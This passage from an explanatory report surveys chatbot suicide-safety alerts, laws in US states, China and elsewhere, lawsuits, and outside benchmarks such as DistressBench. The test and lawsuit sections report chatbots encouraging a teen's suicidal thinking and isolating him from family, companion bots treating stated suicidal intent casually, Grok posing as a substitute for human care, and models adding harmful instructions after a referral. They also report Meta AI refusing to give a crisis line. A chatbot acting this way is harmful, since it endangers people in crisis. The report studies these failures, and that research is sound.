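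Privacy is the most common objection. It is fairly weak for Trusted Contact, since the user chooses the contact, can remove them at any time and gets a warning before anyone reads the conversation. The objection is stronger when a company decides by itself whom to tell. *Anthropic's new privacy policy (2026)*, a post on the forum LessWrong, criticizes a clause that took effect in July 2026 and lets Anthropic share conversations with authorities or other third parties when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary for certain purposes. The post concludes that only a conversation the company never receives is safe from disclosure. That is true, but few people in crisis will run a model on their own computer, and a local model without monitoring couldn't alert anyone. It would be better for companies to publish how often they share conversations in emergencies, and why.

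Schools have more experience with false alarms. Gaggle sells software that scans students' school accounts and alerts staff. The Associated Press found in 2025 that the software had sent one Kansas school district more than 1,200 alerts in ten months, and that officials considered almost two thirds of them nonissues. These alerts covered many kinds of concern, so the share of false alarms may differ for suicide alone. When Lynsay Ayer and colleagues at the research organization RAND studied such systems in 2023, school staff told them the systems had identified students in danger whom nobody would otherwise have noticed. But the researchers found little solid evidence of how accurate the systems were or whether they prevented harm, and there is little such evidence for chatbot alerts today.

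A parent may also be the reason for the distress. Alerts from OpenAI and Meta leave out the teenager's words, which helps, but a worried parent will ask what is wrong. In a 2022 survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, 29% of LGBTQ+ students said that school monitoring had outed them or someone they knew. Larry Magid, who heads the online safety group ConnectSafely, supports Meta's alerts because he thinks teenagers have a right to privacy but parents need to know about a risk of self-harm. That seems right for most families, but teenagers in the others should be able to name a different adult, such as an aunt or a school counselor. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it was exploring this, with parental oversight, but its Trusted Contact feature is open only to adults.

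The hardest objection to answer is that alerts may lead people to hide their distress. Allison (2026), in *OpenAI's new ChatGPT feature can alert a trusted contact*, suggests that the users most at risk may find ways to avoid detection, and Wilcox notes that nothing stops someone from using a second account. People already hide suicidal thoughts from human helpers. In Matt Blanchard and Barry Farber's 2020 study of 66 therapy clients who had done so, 70% cited fear of practical consequences, above all involuntary hospitalization. Alerts may likewise stop people from confiding in a chatbot if they do so because it can't send anyone to intervene.

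Making alerts optional limits this risk, because people who don't want them can leave them off and still talk freely. Meta's plan to contact emergency services doesn't offer that choice if it applies to every adult who uses Meta AI. Meta could reduce the harm by explaining beforehand what leads to a call, and by offering the user a crisis counselor before it calls emergency services.

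## What do laws and lawsuits demand of developers?

Companies introduced many of the measures described so far before any law required them. Legal requirements began in November 2025, when New York's law on AI companions took effect. Several other states and China have since passed similar laws. Families and state attorneys general are also suing companies over harm they say chatbots have caused.

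### California's SB 243

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has applied since January 1, 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as a system that can give human-like responses, meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship across several conversations. It exempts bots that only do things like customer service or productivity work, video game characters that can't discuss subjects such as mental health, and simple voice assistants.

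Character.AI and Replika clearly fit the definition. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini probably do too, because many people use them for far more than the exempt purposes. Gluck (2026) notes in *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* that the wording may cover assistants whose main purpose isn't companionship. The makers of these assistants could still argue that their products don't sustain a relationship.

The law requires a company that offers a companion chatbot in California to:

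- maintain a protocol that prevents the chatbot from producing content about suicidal thoughts, suicide or self-harm, and that refers users who express them to a crisis line or similar service;
- publish details of that protocol on its website;
- use evidence-based methods to measure suicidal thinking;
- report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027, giving its protocols and the number of crisis referrals it issued.

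If the company knows a user is a minor, it also has to disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable steps to prevent sexual content.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an order to stop it, attorney's fees, and damages of at least $1,000 per violation. Someone who merely notices that a crisis banner is missing probably can't sue, because they would have to show that its absence injured them.

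Parts of the law are vague. "Evidence-based methods" might mean the Columbia scale, which a classifier can't apply properly because classifiers don't ask questions. The required report must also cover protocols "to prohibit a companion chatbot response about suicidal ideation." Taken literally, that favors a chatbot that ends the conversation, as Copilot does, over one that asks the user directly about suicidal thoughts, as Anthropic's experts prefer. A cautious company lawyer might choose the first, even though the research gives little reason to think that asking does harm.

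Some child safety groups wanted a much stricter law. CalMatters (2025) reported that Common Sense Media and Tech Oversight turned against SB 243 after changes they thought conceded too much to the industry. They backed another bill, AB 1064, which would have required companies to show that a chatbot was "not foreseeably capable" of harming a child. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064. Lecher (2026) reports in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that Newsom signed more child safety bills in September 2026, which include limits on chatbot sessions.

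### Other states

New York acted before California, but its law covers fewer products. *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) applies only to systems designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotions and keeping up a personal dialogue. It exempts systems that companies primarily design and market for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so OpenAI could argue that ChatGPT falls outside it.

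By the middle of 2026 at least eleven states, including these two, had companion chatbot laws, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026). All of them require companies to respond to suicidal users with a referral. This table compares four:

| | California | New York | Oregon | Washington |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | November 2025 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
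| When a user expresses suicidal thoughts | Refer to a crisis service | Refer to a crisis service | Give 988's contact details and a link; do more if the user continues | Refer to a crisis service; eating disorders also count |
| Referral count | To the state, from July 2027 | Not required | Published yearly | Published |
| Enforcement | Suits by injured users | Attorney general; up to $15,000 a day | Private suits; $1,000 per violation | Private suits under the consumer protection law |

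Oregon's law is the only one of the four that addresses what happens after the first referral. If a user continues to express suicidal thoughts, the company must intervene further, based on clinical best practices. Gluck points out that the law doesn't define this intervention. It could be anything from a second banner to a conversation with a trained person.

The states also differ on when a company has to treat someone as a minor. California's rules apply when the company "knows" a user is a minor, while Oregon's also apply when it has reason to believe so. Oregon's wording would clearly cover users like Common Sense Media's testers, whom OpenAI left in the adult version after they told ChatGPT they were 13. To apply California's rules to those users, a lawyer would have to argue that a company knows what users tell its chatbot.

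According to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), Tennessee has barred AI systems from presenting themselves as licensed mental health professionals since July 2026, and Nebraska's broader law on conversational AI takes effect in July 2027.

### China

China's draft rules of December 2025 would have required a human operator to take over the conversation when a user explicitly stated an intention to die, and to contact a guardian or emergency contact, as the lawyers Zhao and Sima (2026) describe in *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*. Regulators dropped the takeover requirement from the final version, which they published in April 2026 and which took effect on July 15.

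Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* includes a translation of the final regulations. They require companies to generate soothing content and encourage users to seek help if they show extreme emotions. If a user clearly expresses an intention to self-harm or die, the company must provide assistance and promptly contact their guardian or emergency contact. Companies must also collect necessary information at registration, such as the user's age, guardian or emergency contact.

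The takeover would have been a form of warm handoff, but it would have needed a huge staff. At ChatGPT's scale, 1.8 million users a week may show signs of suicidal planning or intent. Half an hour with each would take 900,000 hours a week, the full working time of 22,500 people. The final rules are cheaper to follow, but they require alerts that OpenAI's Trusted Contact makes optional. Mandatory alerts could reach people who would never have set up a contact, but people with reason to fear an alert can't opt out.

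China's rules cover only services that provide sustained emotional interaction, and exclude question-answering tools and work assistants. A Chinese user who confides in a general-purpose assistant may therefore have less protection than one who confides in a companion chatbot. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) puts the top fine, for violations that harm someone's life or health, at about $30,000. New York can seek that much for two days of violations. But Chinese regulators can also suspend a service, which would cost a large company far more.

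China also bans virtual partners and relatives for minors and requires safeguards for elderly users. In a Chinese law article, *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Dong and Wang (2026) argue that the rules define vulnerable groups too narrowly and should also consider users' mental state. That would fit the problem better, since many people in crisis are neither minors nor elderly.

### The EU, the UK and Australia

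Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has prohibited AI that exploits people's age, disability or social situation in seriously harmful ways. The Act also requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI, but it does not require them to refer a suicidal user to anyone. New EU product liability rules may matter more, because from December 9, 2026, they treat software as a product and allow claims for medically recognized psychological harm.

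The UK's Online Safety Act requires platforms and search services to act against illegal content, including content that encourages suicide. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in 2024 that the Act covers chatbots that search the web or let users share content with each other, so some private conversations with chatbots are not covered. In February 2026 the government promised to extend the duties on illegal content to all chatbots.

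Australia has gone further for children. Industry codes that took effect in March 2026 require companion chatbot services to check users' ages and keep sexual and self-harm content from minors. In October 2025, eSafety had already ordered Character.AI and three smaller companion services to explain how they protected children.

### The cases against OpenAI

The parents of a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide filed the best-known case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, in August 2025. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thinking and discouraged him from confiding in his family, and that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm but nobody stepped in. OpenAI denied responsibility, saying that ChatGPT had directed him to help more than 100 times, that he had been suicidal before he used it, and that he had broken its terms of use by getting around its safeguards.

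If both numbers are right, the software detected the danger and the model made referrals, but he didn't get the help he needed. The case does not appear to have reached a verdict.

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that a court had coordinated a number of mental health cases into one California proceeding. Coordination puts similar cases before one judge, but each plaintiff still has to prove their own case. OpenAI asked people to reserve judgment, saying that first filings often leave out important circumstances. That fall, Bernard and Hendrix (2026) reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* that the advocacy group Tech Justice Law expected four new cases to join the proceeding. The group had already filed a dozen cases with other lawyers, and many of those were now part of it.

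Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* describes a suit that does not involve a suicide death. The plaintiff, a man with bipolar disorder, alleges that ChatGPT deepened his delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide.

On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in their own state courts. Florida had sued in June. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, many of them to parents. Suits like these generally depend on whether a company misled consumers, so a state may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused a particular death. An unfortunate side effect could be that a company publishing a lot about its safeguards gives prosecutors more statements to challenge than one publishing almost nothing.

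A Florida case about a mass shooting could affect whom chatbot companies alert about dangerous users. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports OpenAI's argument that it couldn't have known what the attacker planned and had no duty to warn. If courts agree, companies can go on deciding for themselves whom to alert. If they don't, companies will have a reason to send more alerts, including many mistaken ones. They might also review fewer conversations, because a company is harder to blame for ignoring something its staff never read.

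### The cases against Character.AI and Google

A Florida mother sued Character.AI in October 2024 after the death of her 14-year-old son. She also sued Google, which had hired the company's founders and licensed its technology. Character.AI argued that the First Amendment protected its chatbots' output as speech, but in May 2025 a federal judge declined to dismiss the case on that basis so early. A Colorado family sued in September 2025 over the death of their 13-year-old daughter.

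On January 7, 2026, the two companies agreed to settle both cases under sealed terms, according to Intelligibberish's *States Are Racing to Regulate AI Chatbots for Minors After Teen Suicides* (2026). The settlements left open whether a chatbot that responds badly to a suicidal child is a defective product. Character.AI's bankruptcy makes it less likely that a court will decide that question soon in a case against the company, because a bankruptcy filing pauses most private suits against the filer.

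Google was also sued over its own chatbot in March 2026. The family of a 36-year-old man who died in Florida alleges that Gemini drew him into violent missions over four days and coached him toward suicide. KQED's *Google Updates Suicide, Self-Harm Safeguards in Gemini as AI Lawsuits Mount* reports that Google said Gemini had repeatedly referred him to a crisis hotline and that the company would improve its safeguards. The case appears to be unresolved.

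### The Federal Trade Commission

In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test and monitor chatbots' effects on children. The companies were Google's parent Alphabet, Character.AI, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The FTC can demand such information for a study without suspecting anyone of breaking the law.

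The FTC has since opened an investigation that could lead to penalties. In October 2026, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency was examining possible consumer protection violations by the two companies. The subpoenas reportedly also covered their safeguards and privacy policies. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and doesn't mean the FTC has found a violation.

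### Did legal pressure produce the safeguards?

Several safeguards appeared soon after a lawsuit:

| Lawsuit | Safeguard | Time between them |
|---|---|---|
| Second suit against Character.AI, December 2024 | Separate, more restrictive model for teenagers | Days |
| Raine suit against OpenAI, August 2025 | Parental controls with alerts | About five weeks |
| Colorado family's suit against Character.AI, September 2025 | Announcement that open-ended chat for minors would end | About six weeks |
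| Gemini suit, March 2026 | One-touch crisis card | About five weeks |

Some of this could be coincidence, even though it looks persuasive. If a company announced safeguards at random, once every two months on average, about half of all lawsuits would be followed by a new safeguard within six weeks. The chance of that happening after four out of four lawsuits would be about one in sixteen, but the table includes only cases where a safeguard did follow, so four out of four is not unusual here. As lawsuits become more frequent, almost any new safeguard will come soon after one.

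A death that leads a family to sue may also prompt safeguards through press coverage, hearings and worry among a company's own staff. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* (2025) describes how Senate hearings and investigations shaped that year's bills, so the laws were also partly a response to the same events.

Google worked with clinicians on its crisis card, and five weeks is a short time to design one from scratch, so the lawsuit may have affected the release date more than the decision to build it. Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for minors is better evidence of pressure, because the company gave up users it had a commercial reason to keep. OpenAI's February post announced Trusted Contact and discussed the coordinated lawsuits, but it used the word "separately" to distinguish the lawsuits from the feature.

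xAI received an FTC order in September 2025, but four months later Grok still directed users to help only after the most explicit mentions of self-harm. Anthropic didn't receive an order, but it announced Claude's crisis banner in December 2025. It may have been preparing for SB 243, which was about to take effect, or it may have planned the banner anyway. Two companies are too few to be conclusive, but they suggest that an order alone doesn't guarantee a change.

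KQED reports that experts think court rulings are the most effective pressure in the absence of federal regulation. This is plausible because a large verdict costs more than a $1,000 penalty. In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in a case about social media addiction, which gave chatbot companies reason to worry before any similar verdict against them. Internal emails and launch plans would be much better evidence than dates, and the lawsuits may eventually make some public.

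### What the laws leave out

None of the four state laws compared above requires a company to find out whether a referral led to help. Three require it to count referrals, which is a poor substitute. In the earlier example, 500 of a million messages show risk. Two classifiers could each catch 475 of them, while one wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages and the other 0.1%. If every flag produced a referral, a company using the first would report 10,470 referrals and a company using the second about 1,475. The company with the less accurate classifier would look about seven times as active without catching any more of the messages that show risk.

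California's SB 243 makes this harder to fix because it limits the report to the items the law lists. A company that knew how many users had tapped its banner couldn't include that number, though it could publish it elsewhere.

The lawsuits also encourage companies to make frequent referrals, even unneeded ones. OpenAI and Google have both defended themselves by pointing to repeated referrals, so a company's lawyers have good reason to want as many as possible on record.

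SB 243 doesn't require companies to check that a crisis line's number works or suits the user's location. A chatbot that gave a Californian traveling in London the number 988 might comply with the law and still leave them without anyone to call. The law's crisis protocol also covers only suicide and self-harm, so it doesn't provide for someone who is psychotic but not suicidal. China's rules at least address emotional dependence, and require large companion services to assess how they identify and respond to users in extreme situations.

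Guadalupe Hayes-Mota, who directs the bioethics program at Santa Clara University, told KQED that developers should prove they use clinically validated guidelines. SB 243 requires companies to publish a protocol, but this shows only what they intend to do. Legislators could get better evidence by having outsiders test the chatbots and by asking companies what share of users who see a crisis banner go on to call, text or open a chat. Companies could report button taps without identifying users, though a tap doesn't prove that anyone answered.

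## Do chatbots refer people to help when outsiders test them?

Outside tests can compare chatbots from different companies, unlike developers' own scores. In tests published in 2026, general-purpose chatbots usually mentioned some kind of human help, though often not the kind clinicians wanted. Companion chatbots rarely mentioned any.

The best-known studies from 2025 found serious problems. Researchers in Wroclaw tested 29 chatbots and found that none met their full standard for responding to rising suicide risk, and only about half met a looser one. The psychiatrist Andrew Clark posed as troubled teenagers in conversations with ten therapy and companion bots, which endorsed harmful proposals 19 times out of 60. Both studies relied on a few scripts, and their results are now mainly of historical interest because developers have probably replaced many of the models.

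### How DistressBench scores a reply

*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest of the new tests. The team works at Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers. Licensed clinicians and crisis counselors wrote the user's side of 718 English conversations, covering 23 situations such as suicide planning, psychosis, grief and the period after a suicide attempt. The user sends one message in 299 of the conversations and three in nearly all of the other 419.

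Each conversation has its own list, usually of about ten things that a good reply should do. A model drafted most of the lists from the clinicians' notes, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the draft items and added 1,731 of their own. They also weighted every item from 1 to 20 by how much it mattered in that conversation.

A reply's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets, divided by the total weight of all the criteria. This invented example has four:

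| Criterion | Weight | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Names a crisis line | 20 | Yes |
| Asks whether the user is safe right now | 15 | No |
| Acknowledges the user's pain | 10 | Yes |
| Explains that the chatbot is not a clinician | 5 | No |

The reply earns 20 + 10 = 30 points out of 50, or 60%. But a reply that met the last three criteria without naming a crisis line would also earn 15 + 10 + 5 = 30 points. Two replies with the same score can therefore differ on whether they name a crisis line, so the results for each type of criterion are more useful than the total.

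In the longer conversations, the model answers each message in turn, but only its last reply is graded. A panel of three other models (Claude Opus 4.8, Llama 4 Maverick and Gemini 3.1 Pro) decides by majority vote whether that reply meets each criterion. To check the panel, three clinicians graded replies to 75 of the conversations. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the panel's agreement with individual clinicians averaged 0.73, while the clinicians' agreement with each other was 0.64. The panel seems to apply the criteria about as reliably as another clinician would.

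### What the 25 models did well and badly

Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 scored highest, at 88.4%. The median model scored 71.4%, and Llama 4 Maverick, an older Meta model, scored lowest, at 41.2%. The clinicians' sample replies scored 98.7%, but the clinicians could see the criteria as they wrote. Their score shows that the criteria are achievable, but it doesn't measure how well a clinician would do without them.

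OpenAI's best result was 76.4%, for GPT-5.6 Terra. Anthropic's was 71.6%, for Claude Fable 5.1, and Google's was 68.9%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash. Small differences mean little here; seven models scoring between 71.2% and 73.6%, for example, are statistically indistinguishable. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer models, and Rein and colleagues did not test anything from xAI, Microsoft, Character.AI or Replika.

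| Type of criterion | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoids shaming or lecturing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoids harmful suggestions | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Responds with compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognizes the distress | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Gives suitable resources, such as a crisis line | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| Offers steps to reduce the distress | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Explains that it is not a clinician | 8.3% | 84.6% |

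The models were much better at avoiding mistakes than at doing something useful. Nearly all of them would have scored well on a test that checked only for harmful content.

The last row matters least, even though it looks terrible. The model that drafted the lists put a disclaimer in each one by default, and the clinicians cut the disclaimer's weight to about 5% of the total. The row above is more serious, because a frightened person may need to calm down before they can call anyone.

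Some of Muse Spark 1.2's lead comes from its long replies. Its median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. After an adjustment for length, it drops to seventh place, with 77.7%. The adjustment is probably too harsh, since a safety plan takes up space. But the judges check only whether a reply includes a crisis line, and someone in a panic may not read far enough to find it.

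Scores also hardly changed with urgency, averaging 70.5% when the user was thinking about harm, 70.0% when planning it and 71.9% when acting on it, although good replies matter most in the most urgent conversations. The criteria differ between these stages, so similar scores don't mean that the models gave everyone the same reply.

### What was missing after the model recognized a crisis

Rein and colleagues' main finding is that in 35.3% of conversations where a model met every criterion for recognizing the crisis, it still missed at least one action that the clinicians had specified under resources, such as naming a particular crisis service or suggesting a safety step. The share ranged from 15.9% for the best model to 69.6% for the worst.

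It is easy to misread 35.3% as the share of suicidal users who got no referral. To find out what the replies did offer, the researchers examined a random 200 of these incomplete conversations:

| What the conversation offered | Share of the 200 |
|---|---|
| Some route to human help, at any point | 94.5% |
| Some route to human help in the final reply | 82.0% |
| A crisis line or emergency service, at any point | 77.0% |
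| A crisis line or emergency service in the final reply | 58.5% |
| No route adequate to the risk | 8.0% |
| No route at all | 5.5% |

In 11 of the 200 conversations, the model offered no route to human help. If the sample is representative, that is 5.5% of 35.3%, or about 2% of all the conversations in which a model fully recognized the crisis. For the final reply alone, the figure is about 6%. These estimates exclude conversations where the model did not fully recognize the crisis, which may well have gone worse.

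The usual problem was a vague referral. A model might encourage the user to talk to someone when the clinician wanted it to name a crisis line. This is better than no referral, but it leaves the user to find the right service while in distress.

Some of the other failures are debatable. In 25 of the 120 longer conversations in the sample, the model suggested human help earlier but not in the final reply. Rein and colleagues count only the final reply because that is what the user is left with, but the user can still scroll up to the earlier suggestion.

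Little of what the models left out was due to lack of ability. The researchers gave 22 models pairs of replies, one the model's own and one that met a criterion it had missed. Of the weight the models had lost, 85% was on criteria they could apply correctly once they saw the wording, even though they hadn't chosen the reply that met the criterion when asked which message was better. Only 4% was on criteria they couldn't apply. When the missing item was a resource, the models' explanations included a justification for leaving it out in 39% of cases.

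Developers who agree with the clinicians' standard could probably close much of the gap by training their models to meet it. The experiment can't establish whether that standard is right. A general suggestion to talk to a friend may suit someone who is lonely and in no immediate danger, even if a clinician would have added a phone number.

### Companion apps and general-purpose chatbots

In *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight chatbots, including both companion apps and general-purpose chatbots. Most of the team work at the Infocomm Media Development Authority, a Singaporean regulator, and one is at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization. They tested the public versions of Replika, Grok, Gemini, ChatGPT and Claude, and three characters on the public version of Character.AI: a best friend, a bullying cheerleader and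 a therapist.

A language model played six people aged 13 to 68. Each had two versions, one with suicidal thoughts but no plan and one with a plan. Every version had ten conversations with every chatbot, for a total of 6 × 2 × 10 × 8 = 960 conversations, and each ran for 20 turns. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 then labeled the chatbots' replies, looking for nine kinds of harmful behavior and seven kinds of protective behavior. This table shows the share of conversations with at least one crisis referral:

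| State of the simulated user | Companion apps | General-purpose chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal thoughts, no plan | 5.4% | 82.9% |
| Suicidal plan | 17.9% | 96.7% |

Even when the user had a plan, the companion apps gave a referral in only 43 of 240 conversations. Mistakes by the judge are unlikely to explain such a large difference, because it is fairly easy to tell whether a reply names a crisis service. In DistressBench, clinicians agreed on about 90% of judgments about resources.

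The companion apps did offer sympathy. In conversations where the simulated user had no suicide plan, the apps listened without judgment about 60% as often as the general-purpose chatbots did. But sympathy without urgency can be dangerous. When one simulated user said they intended to die immediately, Replika responded with something close to a good-night message.

Liao and colleagues also counted harmful behaviors, such as playing down the danger or presenting the chatbot as better than human company:

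| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more harmful behaviors |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, therapist | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, bullying cheerleader | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, best friend | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

Counting referrals is not enough, because a chatbot can refer users to help and still behave harmfully, as Grok did. When the user had a plan, only 8 of the 240 conversations with general-purpose chatbots had no referral, so at least 52 of Grok's 60 conversations included one. Yet all 60 contained five or more harmful behaviors. In a conversation with an elderly widow who wished to die but had no plan, Grok declined to suggest a doctor and offered to be there at any hour.

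The counts of harmful behavior are less reliable than the counts of referrals. Six outside experts reviewed the definitions, but the researchers did not compare the labels from GPT-5.4, the judge model, with human labels. Two of the six experts rejected the definition of "replacing professional care", the behavior that increased most in the companion apps when the user had a plan. GPT-5.4 may also have favored the other OpenAI model it judged, although it gave Claude a better result.

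Character.AI no longer allows minors to chat freely, so a real 13-year-old would have to get past its age check to have the conversations in the test. Liao and colleagues don't say whether they counted pop-ups like the one Hepburn saw on Character.AI. If they graded only what the characters wrote, more conversations may have included a referral than the table shows.

### Harmful answers and missing questions

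A model can suggest professional help and then give dangerous information in the same reply. Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues saw this in *Between Help and Harm*, when they sent about 2,000 messages from public mental health datasets to five small or older models. Grok 4 Fast often began with a caution or a suggestion to contact a professional, then explained how to do the harmful thing, so a test that checked only for referrals would have passed some of its dangerous replies.

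Across all messages, between 0.3% and 2.8% of each model's replies were harmful, but 60% of those messages did not involve a crisis. Some models had much higher rates for messages about self-harm, including Grok 4 Fast at 17.5%, Llama 4 Scout at 4.8% and GPT-4o mini at 2.9%. GPT-5 nano's rate was at most 1.2% in every category. All five models had trouble with indirect messages, such as a request for information from someone in distress who doesn't say so.

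In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley, Belli and colleagues had clinicians rate 90 simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The aim was to check VERA-MH, an automated test in which one model plays a suicidal user and another grades the chatbot. The clinicians faulted a chatbot for missing a possible risk in only 1.5% of their ratings. In 53%, they saw a potentially harmful failure to ask whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was safe. In 15%, the chatbot had not named a specific crisis service that was open around the clock.

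When researchers later ran VERA-MH on ten general-purpose models, none scored above 30 out of 100 for guiding the user to human care, according to Rein and colleagues. In the version that the clinicians checked, the worst fault determines the rating, so a chatbot that names 988 can still do badly if it ignores the user's reasons for not wanting to call. The scores therefore don't show how many users got a referral. This standard is demanding but sensible if the goal is for people to use the number.

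Two smaller studies looked at whether models encourage users to keep talking. *Evaluating the clinical safety of large language models* (Santos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) collected 180 replies from six models, all from early to mid-2025, to statements that would oblige an American therapist to investigate or intervene. Most of the models expressed empathy, but few consistently gave practical support or invited the user to say more. Claude did best overall and named the danger in every reply, while ChatGPT, Grok and Llama named it in fewer than half of theirs.

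In *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025) applied the same five criteria to longer conversations, in which 43 therapists and trainees played clients who revealed one more risk factor with each message. As the risk factors added up, the model became less likely to invite further discussion, which a user could take as rejection just as they were starting to open up. The researchers tested only OLMo 2, an open model that few people use as a chatbot, so it is unclear whether ChatGPT or Claude would do the same.

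Outside tests cover eating disorders much less thoroughly. DistressBench has only 21 conversations about them, and their average scores fall in the middle of its range. The other 2026 tests described here don't separate them out. In 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, sent 60 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse to the model behind ChatGPT, 20 times each, and judged 53% of the replies harmful. That test looked for dangerous advice, so it doesn't measure how often a chatbot refers someone with an eating disorder to a suitable service.

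### What a low score means for a real product

Apart from Liao and colleagues, these researchers mostly tested models without the apps people use. An app adds a system prompt and often a classifier and a crisis banner. In Anthropic's own tests, adding a system prompt greatly improved Claude's results.

An app can show a crisis line in a banner even when the chatbot's reply doesn't mention one. Common Sense Media saw such a banner in Claude's app during its review, so if a Claude model loses points on DistressBench for not naming a crisis line, the app's users may still see one.

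The low score still matters for people whose messages the classifier misses, and for those who use the model through another company's product that has no banner. Low scores for reducing distress matter for all users, because a banner can't calm someone down or ask whether they are safe.

A high score doesn't prove a product is safe either. Meta's newest models score highest on DistressBench, but the company's Meta AI chatbot at first refused to give Hart a crisis line. Meta has probably changed the model since then, but the refusal shows how a product can fail at something its model may be able to do.

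The way testers access a model can also distort its score. Claude Fable 5 returned no text in 7.5% of its DistressBench runs. Blank responses were most common in conversations where the user became increasingly agitated (34%) and rare in those about suicide planning (0.8%). This looks like a content filter that reacts to hostile language instead of danger. Rein and colleagues couldn't tell whether the filter belonged to the model's provider or to the gateway they used, and people who use the Claude app may never encounter it.

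Those blanks also changed the ranking of two Claude models. The newer one, Fable 5.1, scored higher overall than Fable 5 (71.6% to 69.4%), mainly because it answered more conversations. On the conversations that both models answered, Fable 5 scored higher (74.9% to 72.6%).

### Simulated users and model judges

The users in these tests are easier to help than many real ones. DistressBench fixes its users' messages in advance, so those users can't get angry at a bad reply or close the app. VERA-MH's simulated users react, but clinicians rated the realism of their communication 2.9 out of 5 on average. Neither method can show whether a real person would have called for help.

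Most of the conversations are also short. Models scored 68.5% in DistressBench's longer conversations and 74.2% on single messages, though the longer conversations may simply be harder. In a separate exercise, testers tried to make a small Google model respond badly in conversations of about 40 exchanges, and succeeded in 18 of 20. Because they were trying to cause failures, the result is weak evidence of how often ordinary users would see them. But it suggests that a three-message test will miss problems that take longer to appear.

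Another limit is that DistressBench is in English and its criteria assume American crisis services. A model that gave everyone 988 could do well on it, even though that number doesn't work in most countries. Liao and colleagues' test is a useful exception because its simulated users wrote in a Singaporean style, including the local variety of English, though this may have put some models at a disadvantage.

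Stamatis and Hull (2026) argue that nobody knows how closely small sets of simulated messages match what real users write. They repeated four published tests and then audited more than 20,000 real conversations with a chatbot built for mental health support. Auditing real conversations is a better way to find out what happens in practice, but outsiders can't repeat the audit without access to the private chats. Stamatis and Hull also work for Slingshot AI, which makes a mental health chatbot.

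Using language models as judges makes large tests affordable, but the models make mistakes. The judges that Bentley and colleagues tried caught 77% to 85% of the behavior that clinicians considered potentially harmful. In *Between Help and Harm*, the judge's score on a five-point scale was within one point of a human rater's 84% of the time, while two human raters' scores were that close 95% of the time.

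Even when graders agree on individual criteria, the total score may not mean much. Clinicians graded DistressBench replies and said whether they would send each one to the user. By their own grading, the replies they would send met 66.5% of the criteria, and those they would not send met 58.2%. This difference is small, and the clinicians hardly agreed with each other about which replies to send, so a model that scores ten points higher may not give replies that clinicians prefer.

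Some testers also have a commercial interest in the results. Spring Health, where Bentley and most of the VERA-MH team work, sells mental health care to employers, so it may benefit if general-purpose chatbots look unsafe. In *VERA-MH Findings Highlight Gaps in How AI Chatbots Respond to Suicidal Ideation*, Spring Health promotes its test as the first open-source clinical standard of its kind.

Scale AI's position is more awkward because Meta bought 49% of the company in 2025 and Meta's models took the top three places on DistressBench. To check whether the Meta model on the judging panel had favored them, Rein and colleagues regraded the replies with a panel that had no Meta model. The same five models came out on top in the same order. Biased grading is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the check can't rule out that Meta trained its models on similar material. Scale is releasing half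 of the conversations and the grading records, so other researchers can at least look for signs of such training.

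## What happens when a user refuses the referral?

Most tests of chatbots check whether the user gets a referral, but few check what happens after the user declines it. In *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*, Nepal, Heo and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models from eight companies with a simulated user who kept declining.

### A user who keeps declining

The researchers wrote all the user's messages in advance. Each conversation went like this:

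1. The user discloses suicidal thoughts. Two clinical psychologists wrote 15 opening messages based on the Columbia scale. Five express a wish to be dead, five express active thoughts of suicide, and five express an intention to act.
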